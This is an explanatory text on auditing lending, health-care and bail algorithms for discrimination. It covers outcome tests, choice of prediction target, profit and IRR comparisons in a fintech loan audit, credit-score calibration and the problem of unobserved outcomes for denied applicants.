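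Changing the target can help. Dobbie and colleagues trained an algorithm on long-run profit and, starting from the loans of the most lenient examiners, let it choose which 8.5 percent of applicants to refuse. Profit rose by £38 per applicant, compared with the examiners' loss of £29. A version without nationality, age or gender still gained £33, so most of the improvement did not depend on those characteristics. They found no evidence of bias when they compared the groups' actual profits at each level of predicted profit. They estimate that using the algorithm for all applicants would raise profit by 21 percent, assuming its predictions are right for people who never took a loan.

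### Predicted cost and actual illness

The best-known case of an audit's verdict depending on which outcome is compared comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients scoring in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did not use race.

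The hospital recorded costs and diagnoses whether or not a patient entered the programme, so selective labels were not a problem and the researchers could compare 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at every score.

The system passed the test when the outcome was cost but failed when it was illness. Patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, for example $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients in the top 5 percent. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. Both results are correct, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated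 how ill they were.

The researchers estimated that if Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
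|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models are fairly similar by the usual measures of accuracy, but the Black share of the selected group almost doubles from the first model to the last. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice between them.

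Illness is also an imperfect measure, because the hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. Cost was a defensible target too, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending, so total cost is a poor measure even of the savings.

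After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. In a trial on existing records, the researchers and the manufacturer then used a label that combined health with cost and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They later developed better health labels together, which they aimed to use in a future version of the product.

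### Omitted payoff bias

In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) describe omitted payoff bias, which occurs when a developer treats one predicted outcome as all that matters, though the decision-maker also cares about other things. They contrast bail with sentencing. A bail judge is supposed to consider mainly whether the defendant will flee or commit a crime, so predicting those outcomes covers most of the decision. A sentencing judge also considers blame and remorse, which a prediction of reoffending omits.

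Auditors face the same problem when the decision-maker pursues a goal they did not measure, as with the judge who protected defendants' jobs. Suppose the lender in the running example is expanding into a new town and accepts an expected loss of 5 per loan there to win customers. Its cutoff is 0.80 in the new town and 0.85 elsewhere. If most of group A's marginal applicants live in the new town and most of group B's live elsewhere, B's marginal loans will earn more. An auditor might conclude that the lender discriminates against B, even though it applies the same rule to both groups in each town.

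One way to deal with this is to test several outcomes. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a bail algorithm for New York that predicted missed court dates, the outcome that state law directed judges to focus on. Its developers also compared it with judges on rearrests, violent crime and racial disparities, and it did better on all of them. Concern about those other outcomes therefore could not explain why the judges had done worse. This approach only works for goals with recorded outcomes.

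With software, the auditor can first test the outcome the model predicts and then the outcome the company ultimately wants. If only the second test shows a gap, as in the health-care system, the company has probably chosen the wrong target for the model to predict.

### When the price causes the default

One objection to using profit is that it depends on the interest rate, which can affect repayment. Higher instalments are harder to pay, so a lender that overcharges a group may cause some of the defaults that make the group look risky.

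Suppose 90 percent of applicants in both groups would repay at the lender's standard price, where the lender gains 15 on each repaid loan and loses 85 on each default. Its average profit is then 15 × 0.90 − 85 × 0.10 = 5. The lender charges group B more, which raises its gain on each repaid loan to 27.5 but reduces B's repayment rate to 80 percent. Its average profit on B is 27.5 × 0.80 − 85 × 0.20, which is also 5. Group B pays nearly twice as much for its loans and defaults twice as often, but an auditor who compares profit would find no gap, and one who compares repayment would think that the lender had been lenient with B.

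The best reply is that approval and pricing are separate decisions. An approval test takes the price as given and checks whether the marginal applicant is worth lending to at that price. Profit is the right measure because it includes both the extra interest and any defaults the price causes, whereas repayment includes only the defaults. This reply fits the UK study well, because examiners could not change the interest rate, the amount or the repayment schedule.

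The reply does not show that the price was fair. To check that, an auditor has to compare the prices charged to people who would be equally risky at the same price. The auditor cannot identify those people from past repayment rates if the groups paid different prices, because the price itself can affect default. An experiment that randomly varied the interest rate could measure how much default the price causes, but few auditors will be able to run one. Where one system both approves and prices loans, as on the US platform that Coots and colleagues audited, a comparison of returns reflects both decisions.

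High profit may also come at the customer's expense. When credit costs 663 percent a year, a very profitable customer may be someone who keeps topping up a loan they cannot afford. Dobbie and colleagues say that how such credit affects borrowers' welfare is largely unknown. Their results are good evidence that the company turned away profitable immigrants, but not that the loans would have made those immigrants better off.

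### When later treatment changes the outcome

Another objection is that outcomes depend on what happens after approval. Suppose the lender in the running example pursues defaulters from group B more aggressively, so that it loses 45 on each default instead of 85. At a cutoff of 0.85, its loans to B now earn an average of 6 and its loans to A earn nothing. The gap correctly shows that the lender could make money by lowering B's cutoff, to as little as 0.75. But the gap exists only because of harsh debt collection, and a lower cutoff would expose more people to it. Gentler treatment can also distort the comparison, as Yinger pointed out about foreclosures.

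The auditor can check whether later treatment could have changed the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider this because the extra care given to high-scoring patients might have improved their health, which would have made their scores look too high. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. In the UK study, examiners met each applicant only once and the law forbade them to give advice, so they had little chance to influence repayment after approving a loan.

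Other staff could still have treated the groups differently. The company's data also did not include the cost of serving each customer, so if immigrants' loans took more work to collect, the measured profit gap would be larger than the true one. Dobbie and colleagues think the gap is far too big for such costs to explain. That seems reasonable, since the £570 gap is more than twice the average profit of £267 per borrower.

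An auditor could also use an earlier outcome, such as missed payments before debt collection begins. But the outcomes least affected by later treatment are often the furthest from lifetime profit. An auditor who chose early default to avoid the effects of debt collection would have missed the bias at the UK lender.

The problem is harder when the later treatment is a biased judgement. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish the outcome of interest, such as a worker's productivity, from the measured outcome, such as a manager's performance review. They argue that an employer who wants to hire fairly should still train its algorithm on biased reviews, as long as the reviews contain some information about productivity. The employer should then correct for the bias by changing the cutoff for the group that managers underrate.

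Suppose managers' reviews match true productivity in group A but are 5 points too low in group B, and the employer hires applicants with a predicted review of at least 70. Marginal workers in both groups get reviews of 70, so the employer passes an outcome test based on reviews, although B's marginal workers have a true productivity of 75. If the employer lowers B's cutoff to 65, marginal workers in both groups have a true productivity of 70. Their reviews are now 70 in A and 65 in B, so the same test wrongly indicates discrimination against A.

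The correction can therefore improve the decisions and still make the employer fail the audit. To recognise this, the auditor needs to estimate the managers' bias from something other than the reviews, such as sales or output that managers do not score. Without such an estimate, the auditor cannot tell an employer who is correcting for unfair reviews from one who is favouring group B.

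## Comparing profit across groups in automated loan pricing

The lender in the running example charges everyone the same, so it makes the most money on its safest borrowers, and a group with many of them looks more profitable even under a common cutoff. A lender that sets each borrower's interest rate separately can charge riskier people more. If the extra interest exactly covers the extra risk, safe and risky loans earn the same on average, and an auditor can compare average profit between groups without first finding the marginal cases. Coots and colleagues relied on this idea when they audited the US personal-loan platform.

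### Why individual prices change the test

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of 100 and wants an expected return of 8 percent on each. A borrower either repays with interest or pays nothing. For someone who repays with probability p, the lender sets the interest so that

p × (100 + interest) = 108.

| Repayment probability p | Interest charged | Average amount the lender gets back |
|---|---|---|
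| 0.95 | 13.7 | 108 |
| 0.90 | 20.0 | 108 |
| 0.80 | 35.0 | 108 |

One group of borrowers defaults 5 percent of the time and another defaults 20 percent of the time, but the lender earns 8 percent on both. An auditor who compared default rates would wrongly conclude that the lender had been lenient with the second group, while one who compared profit would find no difference. No loan earns much more than the lender requires, so there are no inframarginal loans to distort the average profit.

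Now suppose the lender estimates a 0.90 probability of repayment for everyone in one group, but only 88 percent repay. It charges 20 in interest on each loan of 100 and gets back an average of 0.88 × 120 = 105.6, a return of 5.6 percent. If 92 percent repay, the return is 10.4 percent. A low return therefore suggests that a group paid too little for its risk, and a high return suggests that it paid too much.

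The argument assumes that the lender is risk neutral, meaning it cares about the average return on a loan, not how uncertain that return is. It also assumes a competitive market. If a lender charged interest of 20 to the borrower at 0.95, a rival could offer 15 and still earn more than 8 percent. The comparison tests whether the lender's risk estimates are accurate, so the argument does not assume that they are.

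### The internal rate of return

Personal loans come back in instalments, so profit depends on when the money arrives as well as how much of it does. Lenders usually summarise both with the internal rate of return (IRR), the yearly discount rate at which a loan's repayments are worth exactly the amount lent. For a loan of 100 that the borrower repays in two yearly payments of 60, the IRR is the r that solves

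100 = 60 / (1 + r) + 60 / (1 + r)²,

which is 13.1 percent. The lender gets back 20 more than it lent, but half of the payments arrive after only one year.

An auditor can calculate the same figure for a whole group by adding up its payments. The table below shows this calculation for ten such loans.

| What the ten borrowers do | Received in year 1 | Received in year 2 | IRR of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
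| All repay | 600 | 600 | 13.1% |
| One stops after the first payment | 600 | 540 | 9.4% |
| One never pays anything | 540 | 540 | 5.3% |

The default rate is 10 percent in both of the last two rows, but the lender loses much more when the default comes early.

Coots and colleagues pooled each group's monthly payments in this way. As a check, they also calculated an IRR for each loan and averaged the results, counting a loan with no payments as a return of −100 percent. In the last row of the table, the second method would give 1.8 percent instead of 5.3. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable, but in the audit both methods showed gaps in the same direction.

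### What the loans earned

The main data are the 79,251 loans the platform funded in 2019. All were unsecured three-year loans, averaging $9,397. The average annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan to the borrower, was 19.6 percent. The platform does not record race or gender, so the group figures use estimates of both based on names.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average APR | Return to the lender (IRR) |
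|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to the other racial groups. Loans to men earned less than loans to women, both overall and within each racial group. The equal-return argument implies that the platform's prices favoured Black borrowers and men.

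A benchmark test of prices would have suggested the opposite on race, that the lender discriminated against Black borrowers, because they paid 0.8 points more interest than white borrowers. But the extra interest did not cover their extra defaults. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid almost the same rate, but Black borrowers defaulted a percentage point more often. Men also paid almost the same rate as women and defaulted more often.

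The gaps are small in dollar terms. On an average loan to a Black borrower, a difference of 0.6 to 1.1 points comes to roughly $30 to $50 a year, because the borrower typically owes only a little over half of the original amount.

The IRR leaves out the lender's running costs, but a fixed processing cost per loan would not explain the audit's results. If each loan costs the same to process, smaller loans need a higher IRR to be equally profitable. Black borrowers took smaller loans on average than white borrowers ($8,668 against $9,402), and men took slightly smaller loans than women. An accurate lender would therefore have sought higher returns from Black borrowers and men, which is the opposite of what the audit found.

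### Risk aversion

The platform is not risk neutral. It aims for a higher return on riskier loans, and it gave the researchers a sample of the curve it uses. The curve measures risk by the cumulative loss rate, the share of the loan that the lender expects never to recover:

(1 / P₀) × Σ f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ).

P₀ is the amount lent, f(t) is the probability that the borrower defaults in month t, Pₜ is the amount still owed in that month, and Rₜ is the amount the lender expects to recover after the default. Suppose a borrower takes a loan of 100 and has a 5 percent chance of defaulting with 80 still owed and a 5 percent chance of defaulting with 40 still owed. If the lender would recover nothing after a default, the expected loss is 0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 6, so the loss rate is 6 percent of the amount lent.

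Under such a policy, loans to safer borrowers should earn the lender less, even when priced accurately. This would explain the audit's result if Black borrowers and men were the safer groups, but the lender lost a larger share of the money it lent to them. Coots and colleagues also found that the lender's average target return was among the highest for these groups, so its risk aversion should have made their loans slightly more profitable. The targets differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point around an average near 6.8 percent, so these differences could hardly have produced the gaps.

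An auditor without access to target returns could use default rates instead, since the two rose closely together in this data. This check is conclusive here only because the less profitable groups were also riskier. If they had been safer, the auditor would have needed the target curve to tell whether the lender had intended a lower return or underestimated the risk.

Every group earned the lender more than 6.8 percent, including Black borrowers at 7.7 percent. If the lender calculates its targets in the same way as the researchers calculated returns, it did not lend to any group at a discount. "Favourable" pricing then means only that the lender exceeded its target by less on some groups than on others.

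### Errors in the risk score

The profit gaps most likely arose because the lender misjudged risk. Coots and colleagues built a blind model as a stand-in for the lender's score, and it underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. These errors match the direction of both gaps.

They also trained an aware model that included the estimates of race and gender. Its predictions matched actual default rates in every group, but it was barely better than the blind model at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would repay. The usual measure of this ability is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen repayer. The blind model scored 0.665 and the aware model 0.667, where guessing would score 0.5.

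The reconstruction is only indirect evidence about the lender. The researchers trained their model on the 2019 loans, but the lender must have priced those loans using a score built on earlier data, and that score could have had errors of its own. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in the lender's prices. The APR should rise with the lender's estimate of risk, so borrowers who paid the same APR should have had roughly the same score. At any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men.

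This comparison is the audit's strongest evidence of miscalibration because it uses the lender's actual decisions rather than a substitute. It also largely answers the worry that high prices cause defaults, since it compares people who paid the same price. One weakness is that the APR depends on market interest rates as well as the score, so two borrowers with the same APR might have had different scores if they applied at different times. That would distort the comparison only if one group tended to apply when rates were higher.

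An outside regulator could repeat this check using only each loan's APR, its outcome and the borrower's group, but finding the cause of a difference in profit is harder. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among many, that borrowers with similar finances on paper differ in whether family and friends can help them when money is short.

### Comparison shopping

Borrowers choose which offers to accept, and that could create a profit gap between groups even if the lender's offers were fair to all of them. Suppose the lender's prices contain random errors that affect every group equally, so that some offers are too cheap and others too expensive. A group that compares lenders carefully will mostly accept the cheap ones, so its loans will earn the lender less than loans to other groups.

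To test this, the researchers used the 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated in three steps how much the lender would have earned from each group if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for.

1. Using funded loans where the borrower received the amount requested, they fitted the regression IRR = α × (aware risk score) + γ × (loan amount) + β × (APR).
2. They applied it to everyone the lender approved, including people who turned the offer down.
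3. They averaged the predicted returns within each group.

Predicted returns were still lower for Black applicants than for other racial groups, and lower for men than for women. They were also lower overall than returns on the loans people took. Coots and colleagues attribute the overall difference to safer applicants often going elsewhere, which leaves the lender with riskier customers who pay higher rates.

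The result makes shopping a less likely explanation, but most of the simulated returns are predicted. Only 14.7 percent of approved applicants accepted an offer, so the simulation assumes the other 85 percent would have repaid like borrowers with the same score, loan amount and APR. People who declined may have had better offers because of strengths that the file does not show. The average APR had also risen nearly six points since 2019, to 25.4 percent for applicants who accepted offers in 2021 to 2023.

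Acceptance rates offer a simpler but rougher check on the shopping explanation. Black applicants accepted 16.4 percent of offers and white applicants 13.4 percent, which is not what one would expect if Black applicants were choosier. The rates by gender fit the explanation better, since men accepted 13.8 percent and women 15.4 percent. However, a group could accept more offers either because it is less choosy or because its offers are better, and these rates cannot separate the two.

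### Price discrimination

A lender might also charge some people more because they are willing to pay more. Suppose two groups are equally risky, but one lives where few other lenders operate. The lender could predict everyone's risk correctly and still earn more from that group by charging it 24 percent and the other group 20 percent.

The assumption of a competitive market fails here, but the profit test still detects discriminatory pricing as the researchers define it, which is a difference between groups that creditworthiness cannot explain. This definition follows the way US courts have treated lending. It includes charging a captive group more, which would be a false alarm if discrimination covered only prejudice or wrong predictions. An auditor cannot tell from the profit gap alone whether the lender misjudged women's risk or judged that women would accept higher prices. The default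 rates at equal APRs fit both explanations. The reconstructed model supports the first, because its predictions of women's risk were wrong even though it had no information about their willingness to pay.

### What an aware model would change

Coots and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the lender used race and gender to estimate risk, which US law forbids. The first version of the audit, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (December 2025), describes two regressions. One predicted approval from the blind risk score, and the other predicted the APR from the blind score and the federal interest rate at the time. The researchers then replaced each applicant's blind score with the aware one and recorded how the predictions changed.

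| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

The correction would mainly raise rates for Black borrowers and men. Women would get more approvals, but their average rate would barely fall. The changing mix of applicants may partly explain why some rates rise without others falling. Black people made up an estimated 10.4 percent of the 2019 borrowers and 18.2 percent of the later applicants. Because a blind score averages over the groups in its training data, a score trained on the 2019 borrowers would underestimate the risk of the later applicants.

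In the first version of the paper, the researchers expected an aware model to eliminate the gaps in profit. In the later version, they say only that it would mitigate them. This claim is safer because they simulated approvals and prices but not the resulting profits. They present the figures as an illustration.

### How much rests on the funded loans

Some of the audit's results describe only people who received a loan, and others extend to people whose repayment nobody observed.

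| Result | People it describes | What it assumes about unobserved repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Returns by group | 2019 borrowers | Nothing |
| Default rates at equal APR | 2019 borrowers | Nothing |
| Errors of the reconstructed blind model | 2019 borrowers | Nothing, but it assumes that the lender's score has similar errors |
| Returns without shopping | Approved applicants, 2021 to 2023 | People who declined would have repaid like similar people who accepted in 2019 |
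| Changes under an aware model | All applicants, 2021 to 2023 | The risk pattern among 2019 borrowers also holds for people the lender refused |

The central finding is therefore also the most secure, since it compares money that the lender did or did not receive. The simulated approvals are the least secure because they matter most for people near or below the cutoff, where the 2019 data contain few borrowers or none. The model's errors for these people could differ in size or direction from its errors elsewhere.

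The audit also cannot show whether the platform's approvals were fair. Suppose the lender that wants 8 percent on every loan accepts members of group A with a repayment probability of at least 0.80 but requires at least 0.90 from group B. It charges everyone it accepts the right price for their risk, so it earns 8 percent on both groups. The stricter standard would have raised the average profit on loans to B at Becker's bank, but it does not affect returns here. Pricing by risk removes the inframarginality problem, but it also removes most of the evidence about approvals.

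Coots and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to pricing. They give the example of a lender that refuses minority applicants at random and prices the others fairly. The platform could have charged Black borrowers relatively little for their risk while turning away Black applicants it should have accepted.

### Do credit scores make the same mistake?

The researchers expect their findings to apply to other lenders, because many rely on credit scores that seem to have similar errors. The most detailed evidence comes from Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, who linked credit bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and examined VantageScore 4.0. This common US score runs from 300 to 850 and predicts whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any account. It cannot use race, income, address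 or age.

Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, the share who fell that far behind in the next four years varied widely.

| Group, all with a score of 650 | Fell at least 90 days behind |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the lowest fifth of incomes | 54% |
| Parents in the highest fifth of incomes | 43% |

The score underestimates risk for Black people relative to white people, as the reconstructed lending model did. It makes a similar error for people from poorer families, so a score based on credit files fails to capture background characteristics besides race. The racial gap is widest among people in their early twenties, whose files are short, and it narrows by age 30 but never closes.

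Other studies disagree. The company behind VantageScore reported in 2022 that people of different races with the same score were about equally likely to fall behind. It had no data on individuals' race, so it used the racial make-up of ZIP codes instead. Bakker and colleagues reproduced this result and showed that the use of ZIP codes was the main reason for it. When they used each person's self-reported race, a gap appeared between groups with the same score. Blattner and Nelson, however, found no such gap among mortgage applicants. Bakker and colleagues suggested in the 2025 version of their paper that mortgage lenders may use additional information that corrects for the score's error. If so, a score can be inaccurate for a group in the population even when some lenders that use it assess their own borrowers accurately.

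There is less evidence on gender. Men and women have nearly identical average scores, but that does not show that the scores are accurate for both. Coots and colleagues cite another study, which found that scores overestimated default risk for women with poor credit.

It is also unclear whether lenders could fix the problem by using better inputs that the law allows. In the 2025 version, Bakker and colleagues found that more than a decade of income data, including income earned after the score was calculated, explained only 20 percent of the racial gap in delinquency among people with the same score. They found some evidence that help from family and friends matters, but concluded in the later version that it was unlikely to explain the whole gap.

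The 2025 version also compares the scores of people with the same later repayment, rather than the later repayment of people with the same score. Among people with no serious delinquency in the four years after scoring, Black people's scores were on average 71 points lower than white people's. Even among people with no late payment between 1997 and 2020, the gap was 13 points. By this measure, which researchers call balance, the score disadvantages Black people.

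The two results are compatible, as the running example shows. Its scores exactly match the repayment rates in both groups, so it is calibrated. But among people who would repay, the average score is 0.90 in group A and 0.84 in group B, because group B contains more people with lower scores, most of whom repay. When groups repay at different rates, no score can satisfy both measures unless it predicts every outcome correctly.

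The fintech audit found that prices favoured Black borrowers on average, counting both those who repaid and those who defaulted. The lender could not tell in advance who would default, so a Black borrower who repaid every instalment may well have paid more than a white borrower who did the same.

The direction of the audit's finding also differs from that of other studies. The studies of the British high-cost lender and of US car loans pointed to stricter treatment of immigrants and minority borrowers. People influenced those decisions, whereas software alone set the platform's prices. This may explain the different results, but the studies also cover different groups, countries and products.

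### Human and automated mortgage decisions

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared automated recommendations with lenders' final decisions on the same set of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. For most US mortgage applications, an automated system run by a government-backed institution recommends approval or denial without using race or location. The lender's staff then make the final decision and can depart from the recommendation.

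| Adjustments to the comparison | Gap between Black and white denial rates |
|---|---|
| None | 9 points |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 points |
| Automated recommendation, credit score, debts, loan size relative to home value and other factors | 2 points |

The remaining gap was about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants after similar adjustments.

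Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the 2-point gap overstates unequal treatment, because lenders see information missing from the data, such as cash savings. They measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by how often it denied white applicants with a given file. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better than their borrowers' recorded risk would suggest, as expected if these lenders applied tougher standards to real risk factors missing from the data.

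This is reasonable evidence that missing information explains part of the gap. It is weaker evidence that prejudice plays little role, because a lender that refuses few people has few chances to refuse minority applicants unfairly. A better reason to doubt that prejudice plays a large role is that the unexplained gaps were, if anything, larger at online lenders that automate more of the process, where prejudice among staff should matter less.

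The prices in that market were also nearly equal. After adjustment, Black borrowers paid 0.01 percentage points more in interest than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.02 points more, which comes to $1 or $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

These results do not contradict the fintech audit. Bhutta and colleagues tested whether lenders treat people with the same file differently because of race, while the fintech audit measured whether people charged the same price were equally profitable. A score that does not use race passes the first test even if it underestimates one group's risk.

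Bhutta and colleagues considered a profit test but decided against it. They had no data on the profit from each loan, and mortgage defaults are a poor substitute for that data because government programmes guarantee many of the loans and bear much of the loss. Lenders also earn less when borrowers pay off a mortgage early, which happens at different rates in different racial groups. Comparisons of returns are easier to interpret for unsecured personal loans, where a missed payment directly reduces the return.

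## What the missing outcomes of denied applicants hide

Coots and colleagues could test the fintech platform's prices but not its approvals. Even when auditors can run outcome tests on approvals, the results are incomplete because nobody knows how denied applicants would have repaid. Auditors can answer some questions without that information, but not others.

### What an auditor can calculate

The table below shows the running example with accurate scores and a common cutoff of 0.85. A wrongful denial here means refusing someone who would have repaid, whether or not the lender could have known.

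| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Can an auditor calculate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% | Yes, from the decisions alone |
| Average repayment among the approved | 92.5% | 88.3% | Yes |
| Repayment at the cutoff | 85% | 85% | Yes, with the scores |
| Calibration at or above the cutoff | Accurate | Accurate | Yes, with the scores |
| Calibration below the cutoff | Accurate | Accurate | No |
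| Wrongful denials | 150 | 300 | No |
| Share of would-be repayers approved | 83% | 64% | No |

The two figures in the last row differ by 19 points, which is the approval gap among applicants who would repay. Group A contains 890 such people, and the lender approves 740 of them. Group B contains 830, and the lender approves 530. The lender's files contain the 740 and the 530, but not the 890 or the 830. If an auditor used only people known to have repaid, the lender would seem to have approved 100 percent of them in both groups, because only approved applicants can repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gap is always zero when measured this way.

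A company can also equalise the outcomes an auditor sees without treating applicants more equally. If the lender raises its cutoff to 0.95 for everyone, 95 percent of borrowers in each group repay. But it approves 64 percent of the applicants who would repay in A and only 23 percent in B.

The approved cases put limits on the gap. The lender refused 400 people in B, so it approved between 57 percent of B's would-be repayers, if all 400 would have repaid, and 100 percent, if none would have. For A the range is 79 to 100 percent. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 43 points in A's favour to 21 points in B's favour. The auditor can use the scores to narrow this range only by trusting them below the cutoff, where nobody has been able to check them against outcomes.

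Measures of accuracy have the same problem, as Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. Suppose a decision counts as correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. Among approved applicants, the lender is right 92.5 percent of the time for A and 88.3 percent for B. Among all applicants, it is right 79 percent of the time for A and 63 percent for B, because most of the people it refuses would have repaid. The gap between the groups grows from about 4 points to 16.

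Liu and colleagues also show that, if fairness means equal approval rates, an auditor can sometimes prove that another system would make fewer errors for both groups without widening the approval gap, regardless of which denied applicants would have repaid. To calculate the exact trade-off between fairness and accuracy, the auditor must assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those the lender refused would have repaid as often as those it approved. The auditor must also assume that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

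### A lender that refuses good applicants at random

Suppose the lender's identity check fails for a random half of B's qualified applicants, and the system rejects them. The lender now approves 300 people from B instead of 600, and the share of B's would-be repayers it approves falls from 64 percent to 32 percent. It also loses 1,000 in expected profit, because 100 of the people it rejected had a repayment probability of 0.95.

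The 300 who remain are a random sample of the original 600, so on average 88.3 percent of them still repay. Those at the cutoff still repay at 85 percent, the same as in group A, so the marginal outcome test finds no gap. The robust outcome test of Gaebler and Goel, which requires both fewer approvals and better outcomes, stays inconclusive because B's borrowers still repay less often than A's. Outcome tests can detect extra refusals only if those refusals change the mix of risk among the people who get loans.

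An auditor with everyone's scores could find this discrimination without any outcome data, because at each score of 0.85 or above, the lender approves everyone in A and half of B. But if the identity check comes before scoring, the applicants it rejects have no scores, and the auditor would need to know that they had applied.

### A lender that ignores individual differences

Now suppose the lender scores A's applicants individually but knows only the average repayment probability in group B, 0.83. It gives all 1,000 members of B that score and refuses them because the score falls below the cutoff it uses for both groups. The score is calibrated, since 830 of them would repay. Yet the lender turns away B's 200 best applicants and, like the lender that refused everyone in B out of dislike, leaves an auditor no outcomes to test. Nor will it discover its mistake from experience, because it will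 never receive repayment records from B.

A lender could use the same method to favour a group whose average score is above the cutoff. The average in A is 0.89, so a lender that ignored individual differences in A would approve all 1,000 applicants, including 200 on whom it expects to lose money. These loans have outcomes, but the outcomes don't show the favouritism, because A's borrowers repay at 89 percent, as their score predicts, and B's borrowers also repay as predicted. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness (2017)* describes a similar strategy for bail, in which a decision-maker favours white defendants by ignoring information that distinguishes them from one another.

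The paper reports no evidence that any organisation has done this on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that inexperienced designers could produce the same effect by leaving out important predictors. A lender with little data on a group might also score most of its members close to the group average. An auditor can check whether one group's scores bunch together, but cannot tell from this alone whether the lender failed to use useful information or had none. The auditor needs outcomes for people in that group to find out whether another input would separate good risks from bad.

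### A common cutoff and unequal approval of repayers

In the original example, the lender has accurate scores for everyone, applies one cutoff and passes the marginal outcome test. It still approves 83 percent of the applicants in group A who would repay and 64 percent of those in group B. Neither prejudice nor error explains the gap, because the lender would lose an average of 10 on each applicant it refuses. The gap arises because more of B's applicants score below the cutoff, where everyone has a repayment probability of 0.75.

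The gap depends on how much the lender knows. Suppose new data show that half of the applicants with an estimated repayment probability of 0.75 have a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.55. The lender can now approve the stronger half. It then approves 94 percent of would-be repayers in A and 87 percent in B, so the gap falls from 19 points to 7, and the lender's expected profit rises by 3,000. Better information could therefore help B's applicants more than any cutoff change the lender would willingly make.

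A lender can also close the gap by choosing a different calibrated score. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness (2020)* describes an algorithm that does this and tests it on survey data about whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, comparing those with more education to those with less. The resulting scores are calibrated, and a lender that applies its cutoff to them approves equal shares of the qualified people in both groups.

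Approving equal shares of would-be repayers in each group does not guarantee that anyone is better off. In the running example, the lender could stop distinguishing A's applicants at 0.85 from those at 0.75 and give all 400 a score of 0.80. That score is calibrated, and the lender would refuse them all. It would then approve 64 percent of would-be repayers in each group, but only by refusing another 170 repayers in A, and nobody in B would benefit.

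### Measuring the gap in New York bail decisions

Two of the researchers who studied bail in Miami and Philadelphia later tried to measure this kind of gap directly. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) analysed 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which 268 judges decided. They defined discrimination as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning that both would, or both would not, miss court or be rearrested if released. For each judge, they combined the two comparisons:

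Δ = Δ₀(1 − μ) + Δ₁μ.

Δ₀ is the gap in release rates among defendants who would cause no trouble, Δ₁ is the gap among defendants who would cause trouble, and μ is the share of all defendants who would cause trouble.

Each comparison requires information about detained defendants, but only one number per group. In the lending example, the approval rate among B's would-be repayers is 530 divided by 830. The 530 is on record, so the auditor is missing only the 830, the total who would repay. Similarly, in bail, if researchers know the average misconduct risk of all white and all Black defendants, they can work out the rest from the records of released defendants.

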